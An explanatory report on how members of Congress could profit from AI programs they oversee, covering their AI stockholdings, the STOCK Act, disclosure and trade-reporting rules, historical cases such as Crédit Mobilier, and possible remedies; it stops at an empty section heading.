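# Conflict-of-interest rules for legislators who oversee AI programs they may profit from

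## How could legislators profit from an AI program they oversee?

A conflict of interest is a situation in which an official's private gain could influence an official decision, whether or not it does. Legislators face such conflicts all the time, because they vote on taxes, subsidies and contracts that change the value of things they own. Legislatures tolerate many of these conflicts, letting farmers vote on crop insurance and landlords on housing, because excluding everyone with a stake would leave hardly anyone to vote. The case for stricter rules is stronger when a few legislators make the decision, a few companies stand to gain from it and outsiders cannot watch. A secret government program to build advanced AI would be a very clear example.

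### The project and its overseers

Suppose a government secretly sets out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It would buy models and engineering help from AI companies and chips from a handful of designers and manufacturers, along with cloud computing, data centers and a lot of electricity. Many such suppliers have publicly traded shares, which a legislator's household can buy.

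The overseers are the legislators who authorize, fund or investigate the program. In the US Congress, several committees would share this work. An authorizing committee writes the law that creates a program and sets its limits, and an appropriations committee decides how much the agency may spend on it. Committees can also subpoena documents and testimony and, for classified work, hear briefings that most other members never attend. Congress could instead give the job to a single committee. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, proposed one drawn from both chambers to address the danger of AI that automates AI research. Such a committee is a plausible model for the overseers of a secret state project, though the think tank did not have one in mind.

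Each of these powers can change a supplier's revenue. The authorizing law might require the program to buy from two chipmakers instead of the one it had planned to use. The appropriation sets the size of the order. A subpoena might reveal test results that a company would rather keep private, and people at a briefing learn who will win a contract before investors do.

### The closest existing programs

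The closest US example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The planned work is more modest than that comparison suggests, and the order does not mention AGI. The Energy Department is to combine federal supercomputers, datasets and laboratories into one platform, train AI models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

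Genesis is also largely public. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), and by October the Department of Energy counted 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Lawmakers can ask about science spending in public. On the day of the $5 billion pledge, they questioned the White House's senior science adviser about research cuts (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

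The private companies, though, are much the same ones that an AGI project would need. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 awards, ahead of universities and national laboratories.

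Companies give the government some of the program's resources. A chipmaker that contributes a billion dollars presumably expects something in return, perhaps later sales or rights to the results. In his order, Trump told the energy secretary to write policies for the ownership, licensing and commercialization of the program's inventions. A legislator who owns shares in that chipmaker has a stake in those policies even when no purchase is up for a vote.

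Some other federal efforts have "super intelligence" in their names, but none of them is the hypothetical secret AGI project described above. In September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the official term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the new phrase in a program's title usually just means AI. The "Super Intelligence Force" is a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious organizations. Building AI is not among its reported tasks.

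### Four routes to private gain

The simplest way for a legislator to profit is to hold shares in a company that supplies the program. If the program grows, the shares will probably rise, so the legislator can gain without inside information or further trades. It hardly matters whether the shares are in the legislator's name or a spouse's.

Legislators could also profit more actively, by trading on inside knowledge. An overseer who learns in a closed briefing that the program will double its chip order could buy the supplier's stock before the announcement, or sell it on hearing that the order is in trouble. Lawyers call such knowledge material nonpublic information, meaning information that the public lacks and that would matter to a reasonable investor. US law already bars members of Congress from trading on it, but a secret program gives them more of it and keeps it valuable for longer.

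Campaign money works differently, because the legislator cannot spend it on a house. A supplier's executives may give to the campaign directly. They may also pay their own money into a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A company that sells directly to the federal government may not, because US law bars federal contractors from such contributions. What the legislator gains is a better chance of keeping the seat. (Some people would not call this private gain at all, and ethics rules mostly handle it apart from personal finances.)

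Legislators could also profit from jobs they take after leaving office. A legislator who plans to leave in two years may hope for a lobbying contract or a seat on a supplier's board. No money changes hands while the legislator is in office, and disclosure forms don't record hopes for future work.

### What $40,000 does to a vote

A legislator might sit on the committee deciding whether to cut an AI program's chip order while their household holds $500,000 of the chipmaker's shares. If the cut lowered the share price by 8 percent, the household would lose $40,000, or about 23 percent of the $174,000 that most members of Congress earn in a year.

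That $40,000 can lead to two kinds of harm. If the member learns that the cut is coming and sells first, the household keeps its $40,000 and whoever bought the shares takes the loss. This is unfair trading profit, and it harms other investors and weakens trust that the market is honest. If the member keeps the shares and has to vote on the cut, voting yes costs the household $40,000. The harm here is biased judgment, and it falls on the taxpayers who keep paying for chips the program should not have ordered. In an AGI project, it could also fall on people exposed to a system that the overseers should have questioned harder.

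A ban on trading stops the sale in the first story but does nothing about the second, in which nobody trades. It may even worsen the conflict of interest for a member who already owns the shares, because a member who cannot sell can save the $40,000 only by defeating the cut.

The assumed 8 percent fall is probably too large for a very large chipmaker, since one government order might be a small part of its worldwide sales. Shares in a smaller company that built data centers mainly for the program could fall much further. If the household instead held the $500,000 in a diversified fund, one spread over many industries, with 4 percent of its assets in the chipmaker, the same fall would cost it $1,600, less than one percent of the salary. This small exposure is the main reason most proposed bans exempt such funds. A sector fund, concentrated in one industry such as semiconductors, would be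 much closer to owning the shares outright.

A rich member may not notice $40,000, and one vote rarely decides anything, though it may well do so on a small committee. Members also oversee a program by choosing which questions to ask and which documents to demand, and a decision not to issue a subpoena leaves no record, unlike a vote. A member can favor a program without being dishonest, since people find it easy to believe that a program they profit from is a good one. The size of a possible gain does not show whether shareholdings actually change votes, which is an empirical question.

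### The Crédit Mobilier affair

Congress faced this problem in the 1860s, when the government was supporting the Union Pacific, part of the first railroad across the continent, with land grants and bonds. The railroad's main investors also owned Crédit Mobilier, the company that built the track, so they were in effect paying themselves. In August 1867 the Union Pacific agreed to pay Oakes Ames, a sitting congressman from Massachusetts and a large shareholder, $47 million for 667 miles of line. Ames passed the contract to trustees for the benefit of Crédit Mobilier's owners.

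That winter Ames sold 160 Crédit Mobilier shares to nine representatives and two senators at their face value of $100, according to EBSCO's *Oakes Ames*. The shares had no market price, but a select committee found, in the House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation*, that holders thought them worth at least twice their face value in December 1867 and three or four times by February. Some buyers never put up any money. Ames agreed to sell ten shares to William Kelley of Pennsylvania and advance him the cost, which came to $1,047 with interest. By June the dividends had reached $1,376, and Ames gave him a check for the $329 difference. The committee found that James Garfield, the future president, had received the same sum on the same terms. Garfield chaired the House Appropriations Committee by the time the story broke. He was later largely exonerated, according to Mitchell (2026)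 in *The Ultimate Congressional Scandal*.

Ames wanted to prevent interference from Congress, not to win a new law. The railroad already had its grants, and he told colleagues who worried about their position as legislators that it would ask for nothing more. But in December 1867 a congressman had introduced a bill to regulate the railroad's rates, and Ames also feared an investigation into its profits. He wanted to give his colleagues, in the committee's words, "an interest identical with his own." Most of the members he approached were already friends of the railroad, and the shares were meant to keep them alert. A comparison of their votes before and after might well have shown no change.

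The *New York Sun* exposed the sales in September 1872, nearly five years after Ames began making them. Three congressional investigations followed. Mitchell writes that the House considered expelling Ames and James Brooks of New York but censured them instead, and that the Senate did not act on a recommendation to expel one of its members.

A ban on trading would have stopped those sales, but it would not have covered Ames's own stake if he had bought it before the ban. The same is true of the stakes held by Representative John Alley and Representative Samuel Hooper's firm, who had both invested a year or more earlier.

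### Disclosure, recusal and divestiture

Legislatures have three basic remedies for these conflicts. One is disclosure, in which members report what they own and trade, and the public judges. Disclosure costs little to run, and it would have made the Crédit Mobilier sales much harder to hide for five years. But it does not remove the incentive, since the household in the example still loses $40,000 if the committee cuts the order. It also works only if someone can match a shareholding to a decision, which outsiders cannot do when the decision is secret.

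Recusal means stepping aside from a vote, inquiry or other decision because of a personal interest, while keeping the shares that create it. This suits a conflict that comes up once or twice a year, but overseers of an AGI project who owned shares in chip, cloud and power companies would face one at almost every session. If many members of a small committee recused themselves, too few would be left to do the work. Recusal also comes too late if a member has already attended the briefing, because they can still trade on what they learned.

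Divestiture, the sale of the asset itself, removes the member's stake and most of the temptation to trade, provided the member cannot buy the shares back. The member pays tax on any gain and loses whatever the shares would have earned later, so some people might decline to serve. Divestiture does not affect the other two routes to profit, because a member who has sold every share can still want a supplier's help in the next election or a job with it after leaving office.

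## How much of the AI industry do legislators own?

How badly Congress needs any of these remedies depends partly on what its members own. About one member in five has a household stake in the AI industry. A committee of twelve picked at random from the two chambers would have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one such member.

### The Sludge count

The figure of one in five comes from Sludge, a news site that investigates money in politics. Its reporters used financial disclosures to count every member of Congress who had investments, personally or through a spouse or dependent child, in AI developers, chipmakers, cloud providers, data-center companies or specialized AI firms. *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry* (Moore, 2026) reported at least 105 such members, with holdings worth between $75 million and $287 million. A month later, *Congress Is Cashing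 In on the AI Boom* (Moore and Shaw, 2026) reported 106 members, with holdings worth between $82.8 million and $325 million.

The later article values the holdings as of September 17, the day before the first article appeared, so later rises in share prices cannot explain the increase. Moore and Shaw do not say what changed. They may have added filings or reclassified some assets, and one rich household's holdings would be enough to account for the increase.

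Two households hold about half of the total. The largest portfolio belongs to the family of Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, whose husband Paul has AI holdings worth between $28.4 million and $134.9 million. The household of Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has between $8.5 million and $38 million. The other 104 households average between $440,000 and $1.5 million each, and most of them probably own less than the average. At the lower figure, a typical stake would be close to the $500,000 of chipmaker shares in the earlier example, though spread over several companies.

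Moore and Shaw include no replies from the members they name. Pelosi's office has said for years that she owns no stocks herself and takes no part in her husband's trades. Asked about Tesla shares, Gottheimer's spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that an investment manager has "full investment discretion" over the congressman's portfolio. The spokesperson added that Gottheimer was working with ethics officials to set up a qualified blind trust, an approved trust whose independent trustee manages the assets without the owner's participation or knowledge.

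A manager with full discretion makes it less likely that a member trades on inside knowledge. It does much less to prevent biased judgment, because members can see which companies their households own in the disclosure forms they sign. A true blind trust would help more, at least once the trustee had replaced the original assets. The risk of bias matters in Gottheimer's case because he also cochairs a House Democratic commission that is drafting the party's AI policy.

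Of the members with AI holdings, at least 44 sit on committees that handle AI safety, consumer protection, semiconductor policy or trade with China. Moore and Shaw also found that around one in five members of the key committees owns AI shares, the same proportion as in Congress as a whole. So AI investors do not seem more likely than other members to sit on the committees that oversee AI, but nobody keeps them off. The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Judiciary Committee each have about ten such investors, with stakes worth up to $9 million and $5 million respectively.

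### Why the totals are so wide

The top of the Sludge range is almost four times the bottom because members report each asset in a value band instead of giving its value. The lowest band for a reportable asset runs from $1,001 to $15,000, and one of the higher bands runs from $1,000,001 to $5 million. Anyone who wants a total has to add up all the lower ends and then all the upper ends. For an invented household with three holdings, the sum looks like this:

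| Holding | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $15,001 | $50,000 |
| Microsoft | $100,001 | $250,000 |
| Amazon | $1,000,001 | $5,000,000 |
| Total | $1,115,003 | $5,300,000 |

The household could own anywhere from $1.1 million to almost five times as much of these shares, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the Amazon holding. Across 106 households, some assets will be near the bottom of their bands and others near the top, so the true total is unlikely to be close to either extreme. But a few very large holdings make up much of the total, and errors in those are less likely to cancel out, so it would be unwise to use the midpoint as an estimate.

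Some of the reported ranges have no upper limit. A member may report an asset that belongs only to a spouse or dependent child as worth "over $1,000,000". When reporters describe a stake as worth "up to" some amount, they are usually quoting the top of the range, and the stake may be worth much less.

Bands this wide make it hard to judge how serious a conflict is. In the earlier example of an 8 percent fall, a household in the band from $1,000,001 to $5 million would lose between $80,000 and $400,000. The loss could be anywhere from less than half of a member's annual salary to more than twice that salary, and voters cannot tell from the form where in that range it would be.

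### What the count includes and leaves out

The count weights each dollar of Amazon and Nvidia stock equally, although Nvidia depends far more on AI. Moore notes that Nvidia's data-center business brought in more than 92 percent of its latest quarterly revenue. Amazon's cloud division has an AI business of more than $25 billion a year, and Microsoft puts its own at more than $37 billion, but both companies also have large businesses outside AI. If AI spending collapsed, Nvidia's owners would lose far more per dollar invested. In this sense, the $325 million figure overstates legislators' stake in AI.

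For a state AGI project, though, leaving out Amazon and Microsoft would be a mistake. Either could win the cloud contract, and both have invested billions in AI developers, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. An overseer who owned only Microsoft shares would still profit a little if OpenAI got the work.

Private companies are harder to value. One House member disclosed that their spouse owns 10 percent of Nokturnal AI and valued the stake at $1,000 or less, according to Moore and Shaw. The Pentagon picked the company in February 2026 for a drone program. The valuation may be honest, since a young company with no revenue can be worth almost nothing on paper. But like the Crédit Mobilier shares in 1867, the stake has no market price, and one large contract could multiply its value before the next annual report.

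A count built on company names can also easily miss what a fund owns, although Moore and Shaw include an AI-focused fund in one member's holdings. In the opinion piece *As Lawmakers Question Nvidia, Americans Deserve to Know Who Owns Its Stock*, Greenblatt (2026) points to a semiconductor fund with 21 percent of its assets in Nvidia. He concludes from 2025 disclosures that five members of the Senate Banking Committee may have had significant investments in it. Someone with $100,000 in that fund has $21,000 in Nvidia and more in its competitors. If a program moved an order from Nvidia to AMD, the gain and the loss might roughly cancel out, but if the program doubled its budget for chips, nearly every company in the fund would benefit.

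The Sludge categories also omit power companies, which an AGI project would need as much as chips. Paul Pelosi owns up to $12 million in shares of Bloom Energy, which supplies energy equipment for data centers, but Moore and Shaw report them separately from his AI portfolio.

### Nvidia in the fall of 2026

Nvidia's recent troubles drew public attention to these holdings. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid questions about smuggled chips and his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. The share price fell 48 percent between its October high and November 20, a period that included the resignation and the company's quarterly results. It rose 33 percent on November 23, when the board reinstated him, according to *Who in Washington owns and trades Nvidia stock*, a compilation of official filings by the data company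 Kadoa. A household with $500,000 of Nvidia shares at the October high would have had $260,000 on November 20 and about $346,000 on November 23.

The government was involved in that rebound. The board cited input from senior levels of the US government when it brought Huang back. Huang later told senators that President Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Anyone who knew beforehand that the board would reinstate him had information worth $86,000 to the household in the example. A large chipmaker's share price can evidently move by far more than 8 percent on news that passes through government first, though this news had nothing to do with a purchase.

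Kadoa counts 192 trades of Nvidia stock by 37 members of Congress or their families since January 2025, the latest on October 28, 2026. These filings don't yet show who bought or sold during the crisis, because members have up to 45 days to report a trade and some November trades may not appear until early January. Several lawmakers who have traded the stock told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that they had no conflict of interest, and some said that a spouse or financial adviser had made the trades without their knowledge. Michael McCaul of Texas, who denied knowing about the trades in advance, has argued for strong export controls on AI chips, which would limit Nvidia's sales.

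### The members who questioned Huang

Greenblatt writes that family members of at least two legislators who questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in December, Senator Katie Britt and Representative Ro Khanna, appear to have owned Nvidia stock. Huang testified on export controls before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 (Hendrix, 2026), two days after House members questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

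Britt, an Alabama Republican, was one of Huang's harsher critics at the hearing and suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety. Alabama Daily News reported that her husband's retirement account had traded shares in Nvidia and several other companies on November 7, 2025. Britt reported trades from the account late. Her spokesperson told NOTUS that a broker manages the account, that the trades took place without Mr. Britt's "knowledge or consent", and that the office filed the disclosure as soon as he learned of them.

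The account had also held shares in the bank JPMorgan Chase. Britt, who sits on the Banking Committee, had those sold to avoid the appearance of a conflict, and her office said the proceeds would go to charity. A year later, the same committee questioned the head of a chipmaker. Which shares count as a conflict depends on what a committee is working on, and that can change while a legislator's holdings stay the same.

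Khanna, of California, is the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Rep. Ro Khanna Faces Questions Over Stock Trading as Nvidia Investigation Looms* that a trust linked to his wife sold between $1,000 and $15,000 of Nvidia shares in early September and a similar amount on October 7, about a month before the scandal broke. His spokesperson said that neither Khanna nor his staff had received any briefing on Megaspeed, Huang or counterintelligence risks at Nvidia. Koehn (2026) reported in *California Dem's wife caught in curious Nvidia trade* that the spokesperson also said Khanna does not trade stocks and gave "zero direction or input into any trades". Khanna supports a ban on trading by members of Congress.

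The timing of these sales is weak evidence of anything. Khanna has disclosed 4,787 trades since January 2025, about seven a day and more than any other member. With that many trades, some will come shortly before bad news about almost any large company. The sums are also small. Even if both sales were at the top of their band, the trust avoided a loss of about $14,000.

The watchdog group CREW reported in *Four senators bought AI stock while Senate considered deregulating AI* that the households of four senators had bought shares in large AI companies during a month when the Senate was considering AI regulation. Two of the purchases fell on the day a committee heard from AI executives. But all four households bought Google stock, which is among the most widely held in the country, and Congress now discusses AI so often that an innocent purchase can easily coincide with a hearing or debate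 on it.

### Shares in defense companies

A secret state project would probably answer to the armed services, intelligence and defense appropriations committees, which already oversee classified programs. Moore and Shaw give no totals for what members of these committees own, but they describe one member of the House Armed Services Committee who bought up to $1.2 million of stocks in 2026, including Nvidia, Amazon, AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC. The member also traded shares in Palantir, Oracle and Snowflake, which sell data and AI software to the military. In *Congress' Newcomers Hold Millions in Stocks Tied to Their Committees*, Shaw (2025) found large holdings among new House members in companies that their committees' work would directly affect.

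Defense companies are also getting harder to define. A traditional list would start with makers of aircraft and missiles, whose shares might hardly move if the government began an AGI project. The companies already contributing to the Genesis Mission, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, would gain most. A member of the Armed Services Committee could sell all their shares in weapons makers and still own stock in all three.

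## What does the law forbid and require today?

Members of Congress may own and trade stock in any company, including companies that their committees oversee, and neither chamber makes them sell anything when they take office. A member of the House Armed Services Committee may therefore own shares in Nvidia, AMD and Google. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed these rules in June in *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities*. Several bills would change these rules, but for now the law relies mostly on disclosure. In *Taking Stock of the STOCK Act*, his testimony to a House committee, Straus (2025) noted that the people who drafted the Senate's code considered disclosure "the heart of the code of conduct".

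The House explains in its ethics manual why it does not require members to sell their assets. A regulator works in one narrow area, but a member votes on matters across the economy, so almost any asset could eventually create a conflict. Selling everything might also cut members off from the economic interests of the people they represent. These arguments are much weaker for a small committee that supervises one AI program, because its members would know in advance which companies' shares were likely to create conflicts.

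Senate rules are stricter for some aides than for senators. Committee staff who earn more than $25,000 a year must generally sell any substantial holdings that their committee's work could directly affect, unless the Senate's ethics committee approves another arrangement. An aide to the Senate Armed Services Committee might have to sell Nvidia shares while the committee's chair could keep theirs.

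### Annual reports

The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires members of Congress to file a public report on their finances every year, normally by May 15. According to the House Ethics Committee's current instruction guide (2026), the report must include assets worth more than $1,000 at the end of the year, investment income above $200, debts, gifts, outside positions and agreements about future jobs. Members must also report what their spouses and dependent children own.

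Members can get an extension of up to 90 days on their annual reports, so the public may not learn until August what a member's household owned the previous December. If the household bought shares in a program's supplier in January, just after the program's first closed briefing, the annual report listing them might not appear until 19 months later.

### Why Congress passed the STOCK Act

That delay was one reason for a new law in 2012. Another was widespread doubt about whether insider-trading law applied to Congress. The law had developed mainly to deal with company executives, who owe a duty to their shareholders, and with outsiders such as lawyers who misuse a client's secrets. A legislator who hears about a contract in a closed meeting fits neither description well. James Copland of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, made this point in November 2025 at the Committee on House Administration's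 hearing *Taking Stock of the STOCK Act* (2026).

Louise Slaughter, a Democratic representative from New York, had promoted a bill on the subject for years. It gained support after a November 2011 CBS television report on members' trades, and President Obama signed it in April 2012.

The *Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012*, or STOCK Act, states that members and staff of Congress are not exempt from insider-trading law. It also established that every member owes "a duty arising from a relationship of trust and confidence" to Congress, the US government and the country's citizens. The duty covers any material nonpublic information that the member gets from the job. The Act created no separate crime of congressional insider trading, so prosecutors would still charge a member under the ordinary securities laws and use the Act to show that the member owed a duty. A member convicted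 of a felony can also lose their congressional pension.

### Reports of individual trades

Under the Act, members must file a periodic transaction report whenever they buy or sell more than $1,000 of a company's stock or most other securities. The report is due within 30 days of the member learning about the trade, and no later than 45 days after the trade. Trades that a broker makes without asking the member count too. The House Ethics Committee advises members who don't get regular notices to set up automatic alerts or check their account statements every month.

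In June 2012 the House Ethics Committee told members that they did not have to file these reports for assets that a spouse or dependent child wholly owned. A week later the Senate's committee told senators that they did, according to Roll Call (2012). Congress settled the matter that August by requiring the reports in both chambers. Without that change, the public would probably learn about Paul Pelosi's trades only once a year.

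The Act does not require members to file these reports for trades in mutual funds, exchange-traded funds and other widely held funds, as long as the member does not control the fund and it is either publicly traded or widely diversified. A semiconductor fund therefore qualifies if it trades on an exchange. After a briefing about a doubled chip budget, an overseer could put $500,000 into such a fund and report nothing until the next annual disclosure. The purchase might still be illegal insider trading, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice it.

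Even an ordinary share purchase can take more than three months to become public. Suppose a member's husband buys chipmaker shares on March 1 and mentions it in April. The report is due on April 15, but the House charges no late fee for the first 30 days, so the member can file on May 14 without paying one. The House clerk then has up to 30 days to post the report. The public might not see it until June 13, 104 days after the purchase.

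The 2012 Act also required both chambers to publish the reports of members and senior staff online, in a database that anyone could search and download. Congress ended online publication for staff in 2013. The House still lets people see staff reports at the clerk's records office if they apply in writing and give their name, address and occupation, although the Congressional Research Service describes the reports as no longer open to public inspection. Ending online publication probably weakens scrutiny of technical programs more than most, since aides tend to read far more of the documents than members do.

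### What a prosecutor must prove

The member in the earlier example sold chipmaker shares after learning of a cut in the order. To convict, a prosecutor would first have to show that the member owed a duty of trust, which the STOCK Act makes easy. The 8 percent fall in the share price would be good evidence that the information was material. Showing that it was nonpublic might be harder, because trade journalists could have been predicting a cut for weeks.

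The member's state of mind is usually the hardest thing to prove. The prosecutor must show beyond reasonable doubt that the member knew about the cut and knowingly misused that information. The member can reply that a broker suggested the sale, or that they sold to pay for a new roof. If the member passed the information to a friend instead of trading on it, the government must generally show that the member personally benefited from the tip.

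The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, can also bring a civil case, where it only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. It can demand the $40,000 that the member avoided losing, plus a penalty of up to three times that amount ($120,000).

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause makes it especially hard to prove what a member knew, because it prevents anyone outside Congress from questioning members about their legislative work. The clause is meant to stop a president from using prosecutors or courts to harass legislators, and judges apply it to committee work and to aides as well as to speeches. The best evidence would be briefing papers, emails between staff and notes from closed sessions, but the clause probably protects much of this material. Investigators can get brokerage records much more easily, but these show only that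 the member traded.

### The SEC and the Ways and Means Committee

The most informative test of these limits began on April 1, 2013, when a lobbyist spoke by phone at about 3:00 p.m. with Brian Sutter, a senior aide on the health subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee. According to the lobbyist, they discussed Medicare payment rates that the government was about to announce. At 3:11 the lobbyist emailed a securities analyst that the final rates would be better for insurers than the draft rates. The analyst alerted nearly 200 clients at 3:40, and shares in the insurer Humana rose about 7 percent within twelve minutes. The government announced the rates at 4:15.

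According to Gardephe (2015), the federal judge in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. The Committee on Ways and Means*, the SEC suspected that Sutter was a source of the leak. Sutter told investigators that he did not recall discussing the announcement with the lobbyist. A House lawyer later wrote that Sutter might have spoken with the lobbyist on his mobile phone but was not certain.

In May 2014 the SEC subpoenaed documents from Sutter and the committee, along with Sutter's testimony. Both refused. The SEC then offered to read the documents at the committee's offices and postpone the testimony, but they refused again. The Intercept (2015) reported that House lawyers called the inquiry a "remarkable fishing expedition for congressional records" and argued that committees routinely gather information by talking to lobbyists.

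In November 2015, Judge Gardephe ruled that Congress had given up its general immunity from such demands by passing the STOCK Act, but that the Speech or Debate Clause still protected documents about legitimate legislative work, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2016), noted that the committee had been considering a bill on Medicare payments at the time, so much of the relevant paperwork could count as legislative. Statements to outsiders such as lobbyists did not count. *Political Intelligence and Insider Trading*, by lawyers at the firm Wiley, gives a "qualified" yes on whether the government can investigate members and staff for insider trading.

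The judge suspended the order while the committee appealed, so the SEC had to keep waiting. The two sides ended the dispute in January 2017, nearly four years after the phone call and two months after the committee dropped its appeal, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. The Committee on Ways and Means*.

The SEC also had an advantage it might not have in other cases. The suspected leak went to a lobbyist, so the privilege did not cover the most important conversation, and one of the two people on the phone was willing to describe it. If an overseer read a secret briefing and then sold shares, speaking only to a broker, investigators would have much less evidence to request.

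### The trades of early 2020

Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold $1.6 million of shares on February 13, 2020. Bryan Steil, who chairs the Committee on House Administration, said at a 2025 hearing that the sale covered every stock in the portfolio except one. Burr was getting private daily briefings on the coronavirus at the time, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, and the market crashed within weeks.

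Burr said he relied only on public news reports when he decided to sell. By mid-February newspapers were covering the virus widely, so prosecutors would have had to prove that he relied on the briefings and not on the news. The Justice Department dropped its investigation in January 2021 and the SEC closed its own two years later, both without bringing charges. The Justice Department had already ended inquiries into the trades of three other senators.

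Copland testified in November 2025 that nobody had ever prosecuted a member of Congress under the STOCK Act. At least one member, Representative Chris Collins of New York, has pleaded guilty in an insider-trading case, but on other grounds. He admitted in 2019 to telling his son that a drug trial had failed, which he had learned as a director of the drug company. Prosecutors could therefore have brought much the same case if he had never been in Congress.

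Copland and Steil both warned against concluding that members have done nothing wrong. The lack of prosecutions could mean that members rarely traded on secrets, or that they did so fairly often and investigators could not prove it.

### Shares in newly public AI companies

The STOCK Act bars members of Congress from buying shares in an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, "in any manner other than is available to members of the public generally". Banks usually allot these shares to chosen customers at a fixed price, and the price often jumps when trading begins, so an allotment can be worth a lot of money.

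AI companies made this rule much more important in 2026. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18. The shares first traded at $111.50, according to InsiderPrint's *Anthropic Goes Public. Now Its Safety Promise Goes on Trial* (2026). Someone allotted 1,000 shares paid $83,000 and could have made $28,500 by selling as soon as trading began.

It is not entirely clear what counts as available to the public. Before Twitter's initial public offering, the House Ethics Committee told members that the general public normally cannot take part in one (*Reminder about the Limitation on Participating in Initial Public Offerings*, 2013). The committee still describes the public's opportunities to do so as very limited. But Anthropic planned to set aside 20 percent of its offering for ordinary investors, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. A member who applied through the same brokerage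 app as everyone else would have a reasonable defense, while one who got shares as a favor from a private banker would not. The committee advises members to ask it before buying, and the annual report includes a question about whether they bought shares in an offering.

The rule does not apply once the shares are trading normally. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised about $75 billion when it went public on June 12, according to Quartz (2026). Within six days, at least six House members or their immediate families had bought between $83,000 and $245,000 of its shares, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Lawmakers Buy SpaceX Stock After IPO* (2026). Some of the buyers sit on committees whose work affects the company, according to Common Dreams's *SpaceX Stock Purchases by US Lawmakers Raise Conflict of Interest Concerns*. CNBC looked more closely at two of the members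 and found no sign that either had broken the law. OpenAI had not gone public by mid-November.

The ban on special access to shares on the day of a public offering also does not cover shares that a member buys while the company is still private. The family of Representative Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, held a stake in xAI before SpaceX's offering, according to Traders Union's *McClain family xAI stake gains value after SpaceX IPO*. There is no evidence that McClain or her husband used inside information, and she does not sit on committees that oversee defense or technology. But most people cannot buy into a private AI company, while a member with special access can legally do so a year before the offering, when the price may be much lower.

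The House Ethics Committee also interprets the rule narrowly for families. In a 2019 memo, it wrote that, in its opinion, the ban applies only to the person who files the disclosure report, and that a spouse or dependent child may take part if they use their own separate money and will be the sole owner of the shares. On that reading, a member's wife could have used her own money to buy 1,000 Anthropic shares from a private banker at $83 each, and the household would have been $28,500 richer when trading began. The member would only have to report the purchase, by early January at the latest. The committee's opinion doesn't settle the question, because the SEC and the Justice Department are mainly responsible for interpreting and enforcing the rule.

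### Prediction markets

Someone with secret knowledge of an AI program can profit from it on prediction markets, without buying shares. People on these markets trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as the release of a new AI model before the end of the year. For an overseer who knew the schedule, such a contract could be a better bet than a supplier's shares, whose price depends on many other things.

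On April 30, 2026, the Senate banned its members, officers and employees from making these bets. The rule covers contracts that depend on whether a specific event happens, with an exception for ordinary insurance. It does not mention spouses. The House had no such rule as of June, though representatives had introduced two resolutions to create one. A representative who bets on secret information may still be breaking the law, because the STOCK Act also extended to Congress some limits on using government information in commodities trading.

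### Enforcement and late reports

Responsibility for enforcing these rules is divided:

| Body | What it deals with | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate ethics committees | Late or missing reports and breaches of chamber rules | A fee starting at $200, and possible discipline by the chamber |
| SEC | Civil insider-trading cases | Repayment of the gain, plus up to three times as much |
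| Justice Department | Criminal insider trading, and reports that are knowingly false or missing | Fines and prison |

The House also has an independent Office of Congressional Conduct, which can investigate complaints and refer them to the House Ethics Committee but cannot punish anyone. According to the committee's *Summary of Activities* (2020), it is the only standing House committee with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The even split makes it harder for one party to use the committee against the other, but it also lets either party prevent the committee from acting.

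Members often file their trade reports late, incorrectly or not at all, according to Just Security. Katie Britt's late report is a recent example. Many of these lapses are probably honest mistakes, since a spouse or broker may forget to mention a trade. The House Ethics Committee treats unintentional errors as routine and usually just asks for a correction.

The $200 late fee is 0.04 percent of a single $500,000 trade. The committee can waive the fee in extraordinary circumstances, and it doesn't publish waiver requests or its decisions on them. Copland testified that no public records show whether anyone has ever paid. A member who wanted to hide a well-timed trade until after a vote could file late, say the broker forgot to mention it, and lose at most a few hundred dollars unless investigators proved the delay was deliberate.

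## Do legislators trade on what they know, and do their holdings change their votes?

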